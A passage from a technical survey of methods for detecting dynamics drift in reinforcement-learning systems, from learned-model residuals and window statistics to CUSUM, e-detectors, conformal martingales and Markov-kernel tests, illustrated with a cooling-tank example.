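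Mittag and colleagues measured the effect of including the action by removing it from both of their models and changing nothing else. With the action, AUROC was 0.010 higher and the alarm came about 6 steps earlier on average. The gain in AUROC was small because their policies nearly always chose the same action in the same state, so the action added little information beyond the state. They suggest the difference might be larger for policies that act more randomly.

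Including the action also keeps the model valid after a policy update, provided the new policy keeps to states and actions that the training data covered, because the model then describes only the equipment. Without the action, the model learns the policy and the equipment together, so any update to the policy can make its predictions wrong.

### Prediction errors from learned models

Danesh and Fern predict future observations from past ones with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. The memory helps when a single observation does not reveal the full state. The network produces random samples of what might come next instead of one best guess. They train five such networks, draw eight samples from each, and use the average distance to the actual observation o as the score:

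Aₜ = (1/40) · Σᵢ |oₜ − ôₜ⁽ⁱ⁾|₁

The subscript 1 denotes the sum of the absolute errors of all components. Unless the components are rescaled first, errors from a noisy sensor can mask those from a less noisy one.

The network can also predict several steps ahead by feeding its own predictions back in. A longer horizon gives a slow change more time to show. In Danesh and Fern's tests, this helped with a sensor that drifted slowly, but horizons of 1, 10 and 20 steps did about equally well when averaged over all types of fault. They treat the horizon as a minimum delay. A forecast made before the change can turn out wrong sooner, but only forecasts made after the change are exposed to the drift over the whole horizon.

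The score leaves out the actions, so it can miss a drift that the policy compensates for. Its AUROC was between 0.42 and 0.67 when Haider and colleagues applied severe disturbances to four simulated machines.

Their own detector, PEDM (Probabilistic Ensemble Dynamics Model), is built for this case. Five networks each take the state and action and predict a bell curve for the next state. PEDM draws 200 samples from each and takes the error of the closest of the 1,000:

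score = minᵢ (1/d) · Σⱼ (ŝᵢⱼ − s′ⱼ)²

where i runs over the samples and j over the state components. The minimum makes sense because nominal dynamics can have more than one normal outcome. If a robot's foot sometimes grips and sometimes slips, about half the samples may be wrong either way, and their average error would be large at every step. One accurate sample is enough to show that the transition was possible under the nominal dynamics. With unlimited samples, some sample would land near any outcome and the score would go to zero even under drift, but Haider and colleagues did not see this happen with 200 per network.

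Monitoring the likelihood directly worked almost as well as sampling on Cartpole, with an AUROC of 0.95 against 0.96. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose state has 23 components, its AUROC was 0.84, against 0.93 for sampling. With many components, small errors in the model can make even a normal transition look extremely unlikely. The likelihood is therefore a safer choice for a tank with one meter than for a robot with dozens of sensors.

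PEDM scores one transition at a time and misses drifts that barely change any single transition. When Haider and colleagues changed masses or actions by 1%, its AUROC was around 0.5, which is chance level. They consider these misses acceptable because the policies' reward fell by at most 1%. That is reasonable if the change stays at 1%, but a slow drift also starts that small and keeps growing, and PEDM would not detect its early stages.

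### Scores that never check the outcome

Ensemble disagreement uses the same kind of networks but ignores what happens after the action. Its score is the spread of their predictions μ₁ to μ_B for the same state and action, averaged over the components:

score = (1/d) · Σⱼ std(μ₁ⱼ(s, a), …, μ_Bⱼ(s, a))

Networks trained on different samples of the data tend to agree where data was plentiful and disagree where it was scarce, so the score is a good sign that the system has entered unfamiliar states. But the score depends only on the state and the action. If a car with worn tyres brakes from a familiar speed, the networks receive the same inputs as before, so their predictions and the score are the same too. The score cannot reveal the change in dynamics until that change has carried the car into states that the training data did not cover.

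Consistent with this, Haider and colleagues found that replacing PEDM's prediction error with the variance of its samples cut the AUROC from 0.96 to 0.49 on Cartpole. They suspect this is partly because the networks often make the same mistake with the same confidence, so the spread stays small even in unfamiliar states.

Distance and density scores dispense with the model altogether. The simplest is the Mahalanobis distance of the state itself from the average nominal state m, with C the covariance of the states:

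(s − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (s − m)

Kernel density estimation places a small bump K of width h on each of n recorded states and scores a new state by how little the bumps overlap it:

−log [ (1/n) · Σᵢ K((s − sᵢ)/h) ]

It can fit a complicated shape that the Mahalanobis distance would approximate with a single ellipse, but it needs far more data as the number of components grows.

Both scores detect a sensor that jumps to an impossible value. They miss changes that leave each state plausible, as many changes in dynamics do. When Mittag and colleagues again scaled the movements of the simulated lander, the two scores had AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.60, while the transition-based score they proposed had 0.81. On Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, the two scores had AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.55, and the transition-based score had 0.96.

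Density scores can also mistake rare but normal states for a change in dynamics. Haider and colleagues found that two density scores on Cartpole tended to rank normal states as more anomalous than mildly disturbed ones, with AUROCs of 0.25 and 0.27. Each run began with a short phase in which the cart moved into position. This phase made up little of the training data, so it looked more unusual than the disturbances and would trigger an alarm at every start-up.

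A density score on states can still be useful alongside a residual, because it shows whether the dynamics model has enough data near the current state for its predictions to be reliable. A large residual in a well-covered state suggests that the dynamics have changed or a sensor is faulty, but in an unfamiliar state it may come from an error in the model.

### Scores on a window of states

Some disturbances look normal at each individual step. Nasvytis and colleagues kept the size of random noise the same but made each noise value depend strongly on the previous one. A camera smudge or a malfunctioning joint could similarly cause errors that persist for many steps. In their simplest test, which consisted only of this noise, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

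Their detector DEXTER looks at the last 10 states. For each state component, it calculates hundreds of descriptive statistics, such as the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. An isolation forest then rates how unusual the statistics are. This is a collection of decision trees that split the data at random. Unusual points end up alone after few splits, so a short path through the trees means a high score. DEXTER averages the scores of all d components:

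Aₜ = (1/d) · Σⱼ IFⱼ(φ(sₜ₋₉,ⱼ, …, sₜ,ⱼ))

where φ calculates the statistics and IFⱼ is the forest for component j. On the pure noise, DEXTER reached 0.89.

The window makes DEXTER slow to react to large changes. With a cumulative alarm rule on both detectors, PEDM detected severe disturbances on Cartpole after 1 to 3 steps, while DEXTER took 50 steps or more and never detected a constant push on the pole. DEXTER also misses changes in how two components relate, such as a speed that no longer matches the change in position, because it treats each component separately. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest running both kinds of detector side by side.

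DEXTER's statistics also take time to compute. Mittag and colleagues measured between 4 and 117 milliseconds per transition, which is too long for many robots that act every 10 milliseconds. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, cut the hundreds of statistics down to two and keep the isolation forests. Training took about 2 seconds instead of 20 minutes. One statistic is the average of the window. The other measures how similar the latest value x_w is to the earlier ones:

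k = c · exp(−Σᵢ (x_w − xᵢ)² / ℓ²)

where c and ℓ are constants chosen in advance. A lasting shift in a component changes the average, and a change in how strongly it fluctuates changes the similarity.

Both statistics contribute, though not equally. On mild correlated noise in Cartpole, DEEDEE had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.80 for the average alone and 0.70 for the similarity alone. The similarity alone was close to chance at detecting altered dynamics in Reacher, a robot arm.

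Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why two statistics that don't measure correlation over time can detect correlated noise. Part of the reason may be that errors in the same direction don't cancel in an average. If each noise value has a correlation of 0.95 with the one before, the average of 10 values varies about three times as much as it would with independent noise of the same size.

Neither statistic depends on the order of the earlier values, so DEEDEE misses a change that only rearranges them. It also ignores the actions. Its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.72 for severe disturbances of the robot arm, while PEDM's exceeded 0.94 on four of the five types.

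The tank's meter errors are independent from minute to minute, so engineers could check the residuals for persistent errors. A run of moderately positive residuals is suspicious even if each one is within the normal range. Monitoring the residuals keeps the information about the action, which DEXTER and DEEDEE discard.

### A score with a false alarm guarantee

Most of these scores have no natural scale, and their meaning depends on the model. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, address this with conformal prediction, a way to convert any score into a probability. As Aljaafari and colleagues describe the method, several generative networks learn which next states are likely for a given state and action. The raw score r measures how poorly they reconstruct the observed transition. Conformal prediction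 ranks r among the scores of n nominal transitions that the networks were not trained on. In its standard form, the result is

p = (1 + number of these n scores that are at least r) / (n + 1)

If the new transition comes from the nominal dynamics, the probability that p is at most α is no more than α. This holds even if the errors are not normally distributed. With 99 recorded scores, a transition that scores higher than all of them gets p = 0.01.

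The inequality limits false alarms on single transitions but not how long a real drift can go undetected. If the networks reconstruct everything badly, nominal and drifted transitions get similar scores, and the detector misses the drift even though the guarantee still holds. The guarantee also requires that new nominal transitions be interchangeable with the recorded ones. Successive steps of one run are usually related, so the false alarm rate in a run can be higher than the inequality's limit.

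### Forward and reverse models: ACTI

A large residual can mean that the dynamics have changed or that the transition was hard to predict in the first place. Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility (ACTI), Mittag and colleagues' detector, is an attempt to tell these apart by predicting in both directions. A forward model predicts the change from the current state to the next one. A reverse model receives the next state and the same action, and predicts the step back. If a transition is hard to predict in both directions, its likelihood should be low under both models, and the difference should cancel the difficulty:

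iₜ = log q_forward(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) − log q_reverse(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ)

Next, ACTI compares this difference with its normal value at the same point of an episode. Prediction errors often follow a pattern within a run, for example rising when a lander touches down. From separate fault-free runs, Mittag and colleagues calculate the mean μ(t) and standard deviation σ(t) of iₜ at each timestep t, and use

zₜ = |iₜ − μ(t)| / σ(t)

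The method takes the absolute value because an anomaly can raise or lower the difference. In Breakout, a simple video game, the signed difference had an AUROC of 0.49, compared with 0.92 for the absolute deviation. The final score is the average of the last 20 values of z.

ACTI was tested in six simulated environments, with ten policies in each. The main results cover four faults: added noise, missing readings, readings shifted to a new level, and a stuck actuator. Only the stuck actuator changes what happens after a command. The other three corrupt the recorded observations, so the averages reflect sensor faults more than drift.

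They then removed or changed one part of the design at a time:

| Part of the design | Effect on AUROC | Effect on detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over 20 steps instead of 1 | +0.040 | 4.0 steps longer |
| Calibration at each timestep instead of overall | +0.009 | 16.4 steps shorter |
| Action as input | +0.010 | 6.4 steps shorter |
| Reverse model added to the forward model | −0.002 (not significant) | 2.2 steps longer |

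The reverse model, which gave the method its name, brought no measurable gain. Mittag and colleagues suggest that calibration at each timestep may already remove the difficulty the reverse model was meant to cancel. The two models' errors may also largely overlap, because both models learn from the same transitions and actions. They recommend using only the forward model, which amounts to turning an ordinary residual into a likelihood, then calibrating and averaging it.

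Calibrating at each timestep improved both measures, but it needs runs that start the same way and follow a similar course. A tank that runs for months can't be compared with earlier runs timestep by timestep, so its engineers could calibrate by operating condition instead, such as valve setting or coolant temperature.

Averaging increased AUROC the most but lengthened the delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. Whether that delay is acceptable depends on the deadline. Twelve minutes after the fouling in the tank, a 20-minute average still includes 8 readings from before the fouling and has shifted by about 2.7 times its noise, while a 12-minute average includes only readings from after the fouling and has shifted by about 3.5 times its noise. A window longer than the alarm deadline therefore weakens the signal at the deadline.

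All these delays are for a lenient threshold, which about 5% of fault-free readings exceeded. In the tank, that would be about three readings an hour. A stricter threshold would lengthen the delays.

### Predicting the violation itself

Operators care more about violations than about prediction errors, so a monitor could try to predict violations directly. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif et al., 2023) does this with the policy's Q-values. Q(s, a) is the policy's learned estimate of the total future reward after taking action a in state s. If a collision carries a large penalty, Q-values should fall as a collision becomes likely.

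SMARLA simplifies the states by rounding. It divides each Q-value by a chosen width w, rounds up, and treats two states as the same if the results agree for every action:

⌈Q(s₁, a)/w⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a)/w⌉ for all a

On Cart-Pole, grouping reduced 424,962 recorded states to 1,659 groups. A list of ones and zeros records which groups the current run has visited so far. From this list, a random forest, which is a set of decision trees that vote, estimates the probability of a violation. The trees learn from complete runs labeled safe or unsafe.

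The spread of the trees' estimates gives a confidence interval. SMARLA can raise the alarm when the upper end of the interval, the estimate or the lower end reaches a threshold. Using the upper end gives the earliest warning but the most false alarms. Zolfagharian and colleagues choose it for safety.

SMARLA was tested on Cart-Pole, on a car that must rock its way up a hill, and on highway driving. It predicted violations about halfway through a run, with few false positives. This result is hard to compare with a reaction time because it is given as a fraction of a run. The highway runs last at most 30 steps, so a prediction at the halfway point would leave the fallback no more than about 15 steps, which is ample if it takes 5 steps but too few if it takes 20.

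The method also needs many examples of failure. The Cart-Pole data contained 215 unsafe runs out of 2,200, and the highway data 222 out of 4,000. Few operators can collect this many unsafe runs outside a simulator.

### A residual or a violation predictor?

SMARLA's training runs differed in their starting states, and Zolfagharian and colleagues assume that the Q-value patterns that preceded violations in those runs will recur in operation. Drift can break this assumption. The car from the previous section can stop before the obstacle on a dry road but not on snow. If the policy learned on dry roads and its inputs don't include friction, its Q-values are equally high in both cases. They fall only when the car is close enough to be in danger even on a dry road, which is far too late on snow. In the tank, the policy reads only the thermometer, so its Q-values don't change before the limit is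 reached.

Drift can also produce groups of Q-values that never occurred in training. SMARLA considers stopping the run in this case, but ignores unknown groups because few came up in its tests. For a system that may drift, it is better to treat an unknown group as a warning.

A residual monitor needs no examples of failure and can detect drifts that its designers didn't anticipate, but it also flags harmless ones. If a maintenance crew descales the exchanger so well that it removes more heat than the model predicts, D² rises just as it would after fouling. The alarm is correct in the statistical sense, because the dynamics did change, but switching to the fallback has the same drawbacks as it would after a false alarm. A violation predictor would not have raised an alarm, because the tank was never in danger.

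A violation predictor is the better choice for hazards that arise under familiar dynamics, such as a dense group of cars ahead, because the residual stays small in these cases. The predictor can also cover drifts that engineers can simulate. They can inject each drift into the simulator, record which runs end in a violation, and give the predictor the recent residuals as an extra input. For drifts that are unforeseen or that the policy's own inputs do not show, the residual is the only one of the two signals likely to react in time.

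Engineers can also calculate the consequences of a residual before acting on it. In the tank, an average residual of 0.5σ corresponds to 40 minutes from the fouling to the limit. Suppose the first 10 readings after the fouling have this average. An average of 10 readings has a standard error of about 0.3σ, so the true loss could plausibly be 1.1σ. At 0.5σ, the tank would have 30 minutes left and the 8-minute fallback could wait, but at 1.1σ it would have little more than 8 minutes left and the fallback would have to start at once.

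## Turning the signal into an alarm: delay against false alarms

The simplest alarm rule compares each residual with a fixed threshold. In the cooling tank, a threshold of 3.07σ gives one false alarm every 940 minutes on average. Few residuals exceed this threshold after the fouling, so the alarm takes an average of 52 minutes, while the tank reaches its limit in 20 minutes.

This rule is fine for large shifts. If the average residual jumped to 4σ, about four readings in five would exceed the threshold, so the first reading after the jump would usually trigger the alarm. The rule is slow to detect small, persistent shifts because it tests each reading separately. Ten readings of 1.5σ in a row would not trigger it, although a clean exchanger would practically never produce such a run.

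Averaging the latest readings uses more of the evidence, but someone has to choose how many to average. CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, sets that number from the data.

### CUSUM from the likelihood ratio

Let p be the probability density of a residual under nominal dynamics and q its density under drift. The log-likelihood ratio of a reading x is

ℓ(x) = log [q(x) / p(x)]

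It is positive if the reading is more likely under drift and negative if it is more likely under nominal dynamics. For independent readings, the evidence that drift began at reading k is the sum of ℓ from reading k to the latest reading n. Since nobody knows k, CUSUM uses whichever starting point gives the largest sum, or zero if every sum is negative:

Sₙ = max(0, maxₖ [ℓ(xₖ) + … + ℓ(xₙ)])

The alarm sounds when Sₙ reaches a threshold h. The detector doesn't need to store old readings or try every k. A new reading adds the same amount to every earlier starting point, so the best one remains the best unless its sum has fallen below zero, in which case a fresh start is better. This gives the recursion

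Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ)), with S₀ = 0

In the tank, p and q are bell curves with standard deviation σ and means 0 and σ. With x measured in units of σ, the log-likelihood ratio is

ℓ(x) = x²/2 − (x − 1)²/2 = x − 0.5

The amount subtracted from each residual, here 0.5σ, is called the slack, and it is half the shift that the detector is designed for. Here is an invented run in which the exchanger fouls just after minute 4 and the threshold is h = 4:

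| Minute | Residual (in σ) | Residual minus slack | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 8 | −0.1 | −0.6 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 11 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| 12 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 4.4 (alarm) |

The alarm comes at the eighth reading after fouling begins, although no residual reaches 2σ. A sum of 4.4 means that these eight readings are about 80 (e^4.4) times as likely under fouling as under nominal dynamics. The sum was last zero at minute 4, which gives the operator a rough estimate of when the fouling began.

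The reset at zero is essential. Without it, the sum would fall by an average of 0.5 a minute while the exchanger is clean. After 1,000 clean minutes it would be near −500, and after the fouling it would take about another 1,000 minutes to get back to zero.

### Lorden's criterion and the Kullback–Leibler divergence

A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer and real alarms later. Comparing detectors fairly therefore requires fixing one of the two quantities. Page measured delay only for a change at the very start of monitoring. Gary Lorden proposed a stricter standard in 1971, which *Beyond boundaries* (2024) describes as the first minimax theory of the problem, meaning one that minimises the worst case. Among all detectors whose mean time to a false alarm is at least γ, Lorden's criterion prefers the one with the smallest value of

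sup_ν ess sup E_ν[(N − ν)⁺ | x₁, …, x_ν]

Here ν is the last reading before the change and N is the reading at which the alarm sounds. The superscript + means that an alarm before the change counts as zero delay. The expression is the mean delay for the worst change point and the worst readings before it. For CUSUM, the worst case is a sum of zero when the change occurs, because any higher sum is already closer to the alarm threshold.

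How small this delay can be depends on how different p and q are. The relevant measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio of a reading under drift:

KL(q‖p) = E_q[log (q(x) / p(x))]

The divergence is the average amount that each reading after the change adds to the sum, before any reset. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, it is half the square of the shift, measured in units of σ. The tank's shift is 1σ, so its divergence is 0.5.

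Lorden showed that the smallest achievable delay grows like

log γ / KL(q‖p)

as γ increases, and that CUSUM attains this limit. Part of the argument is short. Imagine a separate test that starts at each reading and adds up ℓ without resets. Under nominal dynamics, the likelihood ratio q/p has mean 1, and the probability that a given test ever reaches a ratio of e^h is at most e^−h. CUSUM raises an alarm as soon as one of these tests reaches e^h, and Lorden proved that its mean time to a false alarm is then at least e^h. Setting h = log γ therefore guarantees a mean of at least γ. After the change, the sum rises by KL per reading on average and takes about h / KL readings to reach the threshold.

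George Moustakides strengthened this result in 1986. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) reports his proof that CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion for every γ of at least 1, provided that its threshold makes the mean time to a false alarm equal to γ. The theorem requires independent readings, an abrupt change, and known distributions before and after the change.

### Thresholds for the cooling tank

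The guaranteed threshold log γ is higher than necessary. An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives more accurate values for bell-curve residuals. Let Δ be the average residual minus the slack, in units of σ, and let b = h + 1.166, where the added constant corrects for the sum overshooting the threshold. Then

mean number of readings until an alarm ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

For the clean tank, Δ is −0.5 and the formula gives a mean time to a false alarm of 2(e^b − b − 1). For the fouled tank, Δ is 0.5 and the formula gives a mean delay, starting from a sum of zero, of 2(b − 1 + e^−b). The last column of the table gives the mean delay of a threshold on single residuals, set to give the same mean time to a false alarm.

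| Threshold h | Mean time to a false alarm | Mean delay, CUSUM | Mean delay, single residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 340 min | 8.3 min | 25 min |
| 5 | 940 min | 10.3 min | 52 min |
| 5.8 | 2,180 min (36 hours) | 12.0 min | 97 min |
| 8.8 | 42,600 min (about a month) | 17.9 min | 930 min |

Reducing false alarms from one every 16 hours to one a month adds less than 8 minutes to CUSUM's delay, but more than 14 hours to that of the rule for single residuals. CUSUM's mean delay is then 17.9 minutes, which still exceeds the tank's 12-minute deadline. By Moustakides' theorem, no other detector that reads this meter once a minute and has only one false alarm a month can have a shorter worst-case mean delay. To bring the mean delay down to 12 minutes, the operator would have to accept a false alarm every day and a half. Even then, many alarms would be late, because 12 minutes is only the average.

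Lorden's limit overstates the delay by 3 to 4 minutes in every row. For one false alarm a month, it gives 10.7 / 0.5, or about 21 minutes. But it describes the growth in delay well. Each tenfold increase in the mean time to a false alarm adds log 10 / 0.5, or 4.6 minutes.

A better meter would help far more than a better alarm rule. Halving the meter's noise makes the same fouling shift the residual by two standard deviations instead of one, which raises the divergence from 0.5 to 2. With its slack adjusted to the new shift, CUSUM has a mean delay of about 5 minutes at one false alarm a month.

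The mean time to a false alarm is also a poor predictor of when the first one will come. Under nominal dynamics, the chance of an alarm is nearly the same every minute once CUSUM has been running for a while. If the mean is a month, the chance is about 3% per day, including the first day.

### When the size of the drift is unknown

The slack of 0.5σ is meant for a shift of σ, but fouling can cause a loss of any size. With h = 5, the formula above gives a mean delay of 38 minutes for a loss of 0.5σ and 3.9 minutes for a loss of 2σ. Both exceed the alarm deadlines for these losses, which are 32 and 2 minutes. A slack of 0.25σ, with the threshold raised to keep false alarms at one in 940 minutes, would detect the 0.5σ loss in about 31 minutes but would be slower for larger losses.

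The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) rule estimates the shift from the data instead. For each possible starting point k, it takes the shift that fits the readings since k best, which is their average. With bell-curve residuals in units of σ, the statistic is

Gₙ = maxₖ (xₖ + … + xₙ)² / (2(n − k + 1))

If only positive shifts matter, the rule ignores negative sums. Suppose the residuals since the change add up to 8. With 4 residuals, the average is 2, the GLR statistic is 8, and CUSUM with a slack of 0.5 gives 6. With 16 residuals, the average is 0.5, the GLR statistic is 2, and CUSUM gives 0.

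Because the GLR rule estimates the shift from the data, it can also fit noise. A single reading of 3σ gives a GLR statistic of 4.5 but adds only 2.5 to CUSUM. The GLR rule therefore needs a higher threshold than CUSUM to keep false alarms equally rare, which lengthens the delay.

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) describes two further difficulties. First, memory and computation time per reading grow at least linearly with the length of the run. The usual remedy is to consider only starting points within a recent window, but the best window length depends on the unknown drift. An alarm deadline makes part of this choice easier, because evidence older than the longest deadline the detector has to meet can only contribute to a late alarm. Second, most of the theory describes the limit of extremely rare false alarms, so for a realistic threshold engineers usually find the mean time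 to a false alarm by simulation. This requires a good model of the nominal residuals.

### E-detectors

Shin and colleagues developed e-detectors to guarantee the mean time to a false alarm without such a model. An e-detector is a score Mₙ that is never negative and satisfies

E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

under every distribution that counts as nominal, for every rule τ that decides when to stop from the data so far. The guarantee follows in one line. If the alarm sounds at time N, when the score first reaches γ, then E[N] ≥ E[M_N] ≥ γ. The threshold is simply the required mean time to a false alarm.

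One way to build such a score is to bet against the nominal dynamics. Suppose that a gambler adds 1 euro to the stake every minute and bets everything on drift. Reading n multiplies the stake by a factor Lₙ, so

Mₙ = Lₙ · (Mₙ₋₁ + 1)

The factor must never be negative, and its average under nominal dynamics, given all earlier readings, must be at most 1. The bets are then fair or unfavourable, so on average the gambler has no more than the amount paid in. Without drift, reaching γ euros therefore takes at least γ minutes on average. If L is the likelihood ratio q/p, this recursion is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, a classical alternative to CUSUM. Replacing Mₙ₋₁ + 1 with the larger of Mₙ₋₁ and 1 gives CUSUM in exponential form. Shin and colleagues recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts version when both use the threshold γ, because its score is never lower, so its alarm is never later.

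The delay depends on how much engineers know about the noise. Suppose they know only that the clean tank's residual never exceeds 5σ in either direction and averages at most zero given the past. Then L = 1 + 0.2x is a valid factor. If the fouled residuals are normally distributed, log L averages about 0.17 per minute, and reaching a threshold of 42,600 takes roughly an hour.

If engineers also know that the errors have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, they can use L = e^(x − 0.5), which is the tank's likelihood ratio. For independent readings after the change, Shin and colleagues give the bound

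mean delay ≤ log γ / E[log L] + Var[log L] / (E[log L])² + 1

With an average of 0.5 and a variance of 1, this is about 26 minutes at one false alarm a month. The optimum of 17.9 minutes requires knowing the whole distribution, so the weaker assumption adds at most about 8 minutes of delay here.

E-detectors can also handle drifts of unknown size, because an average of several e-detectors is still an e-detector. Engineers could run ten, each with a bet for a different shift, and monitor their average. The average is at least a tenth of the best score, so the alarm sounds by the time the best score reaches ten times the threshold. In the tank, waiting for that higher score adds about 4.6 minutes. Taking the maximum of the ten scores would be faster but generally loses the guarantee. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes that the number of bets needed depends on the threshold and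 on how far apart the nominal and drifted distributions are.

Shin and colleagues demonstrated the method on eight seasons of a basketball team's score differences, for which there is no reliable simulator. They assumed only that no difference exceeded 80 points and that the nominal average was at most −1. The detector, set to guarantee an average of at least 1,000 games before a false alarm, found an improvement during the 2014–15 season.

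### Conformal test martingales

An e-detector still requires some knowledge of the nominal residuals, such as their average. Conformal test martingales require only exchangeability, meaning that every order of the readings is equally likely. Independent readings from any single distribution satisfy this.

As in conformal prediction, each residual's rank gives a p-value, but the ranking covers all residuals so far, and a higher residual gets a higher p-value. A random adjustment spreads the p-values evenly between 0 and 1. Under exchangeability, the newest residual is equally likely to have any rank, so the resulting p-values are independent and uniform on that interval. As *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) explains, the detector gambles against this uniformity. With a betting function f that averages 1 over the interval, the gambler's capital is

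Sₙ = f(p₁) · f(p₂) · … · f(pₙ)

If the dynamics never change, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. This is a stronger guarantee than a long mean time to a false alarm, because it holds for a run of any length.

Like a sum without resets, the capital shrinks during a long clean run and has to recover after the change, which delays the alarm. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) gives an example in which the delay is almost certain to be at least about 9% of the length of the clean run. After a clean month, that would be more than two and a half days.

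*Testing randomness* (2019) describes a conformal form of CUSUM, which raises an alarm when the capital has grown by a factor of γ since some earlier moment. This guarantees that the mean time to a false alarm is at least γ. But Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that with a poorly chosen betting function, the detection delay can grow like √γ, much faster than log γ.

Their own detector starts a new set of bets at every reading and mixes many betting functions. In a simulation with a shift of 1.2 standard deviations and a 5% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, restarting cut the median delay about 350-fold for the latest change point tested. They also prove that the full method, which learns from recent ranks which bets to make, attains Lorden's limit of log γ / KL without being given either distribution.

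That proof helps little with a 12-minute deadline. The method learns from a histogram of recent ranks, and the number of bins grows with log γ. Under the published formula, the histogram gets a second bin only when log γ reaches 256. For one false alarm a month, log γ is 10.7, so the histogram has a single bin and the detector learns nothing from it. The detector can still catch a shift that makes high ranks more common, as fouling does, because its betting functions are designed for such shifts.

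A detector that uses the running system as its own reference can also miss fouling that starts soon after monitoring begins, because most residuals in the ranking soon come from the fouled exchanger and fouling becomes the new normal. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that this problem is unavoidable in general. If a detector limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm for every possible nominal distribution, it cannot be certain to detect every change that occurs at a fixed time, however long it runs. A recording from a tank known to be clean avoids the problem by providing a longer nominal history.

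### What correlated residuals do to the false alarm rate

Correlated errors build up in CUSUM's sum just as they do in an average. Suppose the heat meter's errors have a correlation of 0.5 when they are one minute apart, and the correlation halves with each further minute. A sum of many such errors has three times the variance of a sum of independent ones. The mean time to a false alarm then grows roughly like e^(h/3) instead of e^h. At h = 8.8, it falls from a month to a few hours, even though each individual residual has the same distribution as before.

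Engineers can remove this correlation by predicting each error from the previous one and monitoring what is left. This restores the false alarm rate but not the detection speed. The prediction also removes half of the shift after the first minute, and the divergence per reading drops to a third of what it was. With one false alarm a month, the mean delay is about 45 minutes.

*Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (2019) also found that CUSUM has difficulty with shifts in positively correlated data. A different detector may not help much. In *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017) compared CUSUM with Shiryaev–Roberts on data in which each value depends on the previous one. CUSUM was slightly better for all the parameters they tried, and their numerical results suggest that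 both are close to optimal.

Errors in a learned dynamics model often cause correlation between residuals. If the model overestimates the heat removed at one valve setting by 0.3σ, every residual is too high for as long as the policy keeps that setting. The clean sum then falls by 0.2 a minute instead of 0.5, and Siegmund's formula gives a false alarm about every 10 hours at h = 8.8. The bias also breaks the e-detector's assumption that the average is at most zero, and a switch to that valve setting breaks the exchangeability that conformal tests assume.

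### Detectors for Markov dynamics

If engineers know the transition kernels, they can include the dependence in the likelihood ratio. For a change from kernel P to kernel Q, CUSUM adds up

ℓₜ = log [Q(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) / P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)]

where P and Q stand for probability densities if the state is continuous. The policy's own probability of choosing action aₜ appears in both numerator and denominator and cancels, so the detector doesn't need to know the policy. According to *Change, dependence, and discovery*, Tze Leung Lai extended Lorden's theory to dependent data of this kind in 1998. Under a condition on the average log-likelihood ratio, CUSUM with the threshold log γ is still optimal in the limit of rare false alarms.

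In practice, nobody knows Q in advance, and P is known only through data. Chen, Tang and Gupta (2022), in *Change Detection of Markov Kernels with Unknown Pre and Post Change Kernel*, compare recent transitions directly with a clean recording. Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a similarity function k, which is also called a kernel but has nothing to do with the transition kernel. For recorded transitions X and recent transitions Y,

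MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)]

where X′ and Y′ are independent copies. With a suitable k, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are the same. At every step, their detector calculates the MMD between the latest transitions and the recording, subtracts an allowance for estimation error, and adds the result to a CUSUM.

Each data point is a pair of consecutive states, because a change in dynamics can leave the distribution of single states the same. For example, if a machine switches between two modes with probability 0.1 per step, and later with probability 0.9, it spends half its time in each mode before and after the change, but pairs with a switch become nine times as common. However, the distribution of pairs also depends on which states the system visits, so a new policy can trigger an alarm even if the dynamics are unchanged.

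Chen, Tang and Gupta prove that the mean time to a false alarm grows exponentially with the threshold while the delay grows linearly, as with ordinary CUSUM. Their proof requires both kernels to be uniformly ergodic, meaning that the effect of the starting state fades at a minimum rate and the system settles into a stable pattern. A clean tank may settle this way, but a fouled one warms steadily until it reaches the limit. For such a drift, the test is better suited to residuals, which settle at a new average.

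*Data-Driven Quickest Change Detection in (Hidden) Markov Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reduces the computation by calculating the MMD once per block of m readings instead of at every step. It also extends the method to systems whose state is only partly observed. In simulations, its detector had a shorter delay than Chen, Tang and Gupta's at the same false alarm rate.

The drawback is that an alarm can sound only at the end of a block, and the blocks have to be long for the guarantees to hold. Even with independent readings and the largest possible MMD, the formulas for false alarms and delay apply together only if a block has at least 18 readings, which is already longer than the tank's deadline. For a shift of one σ and a bell-shaped similarity function of the best width, a block needs about 145 readings. Shorter blocks may work in practice, but the guarantees don't cover them.

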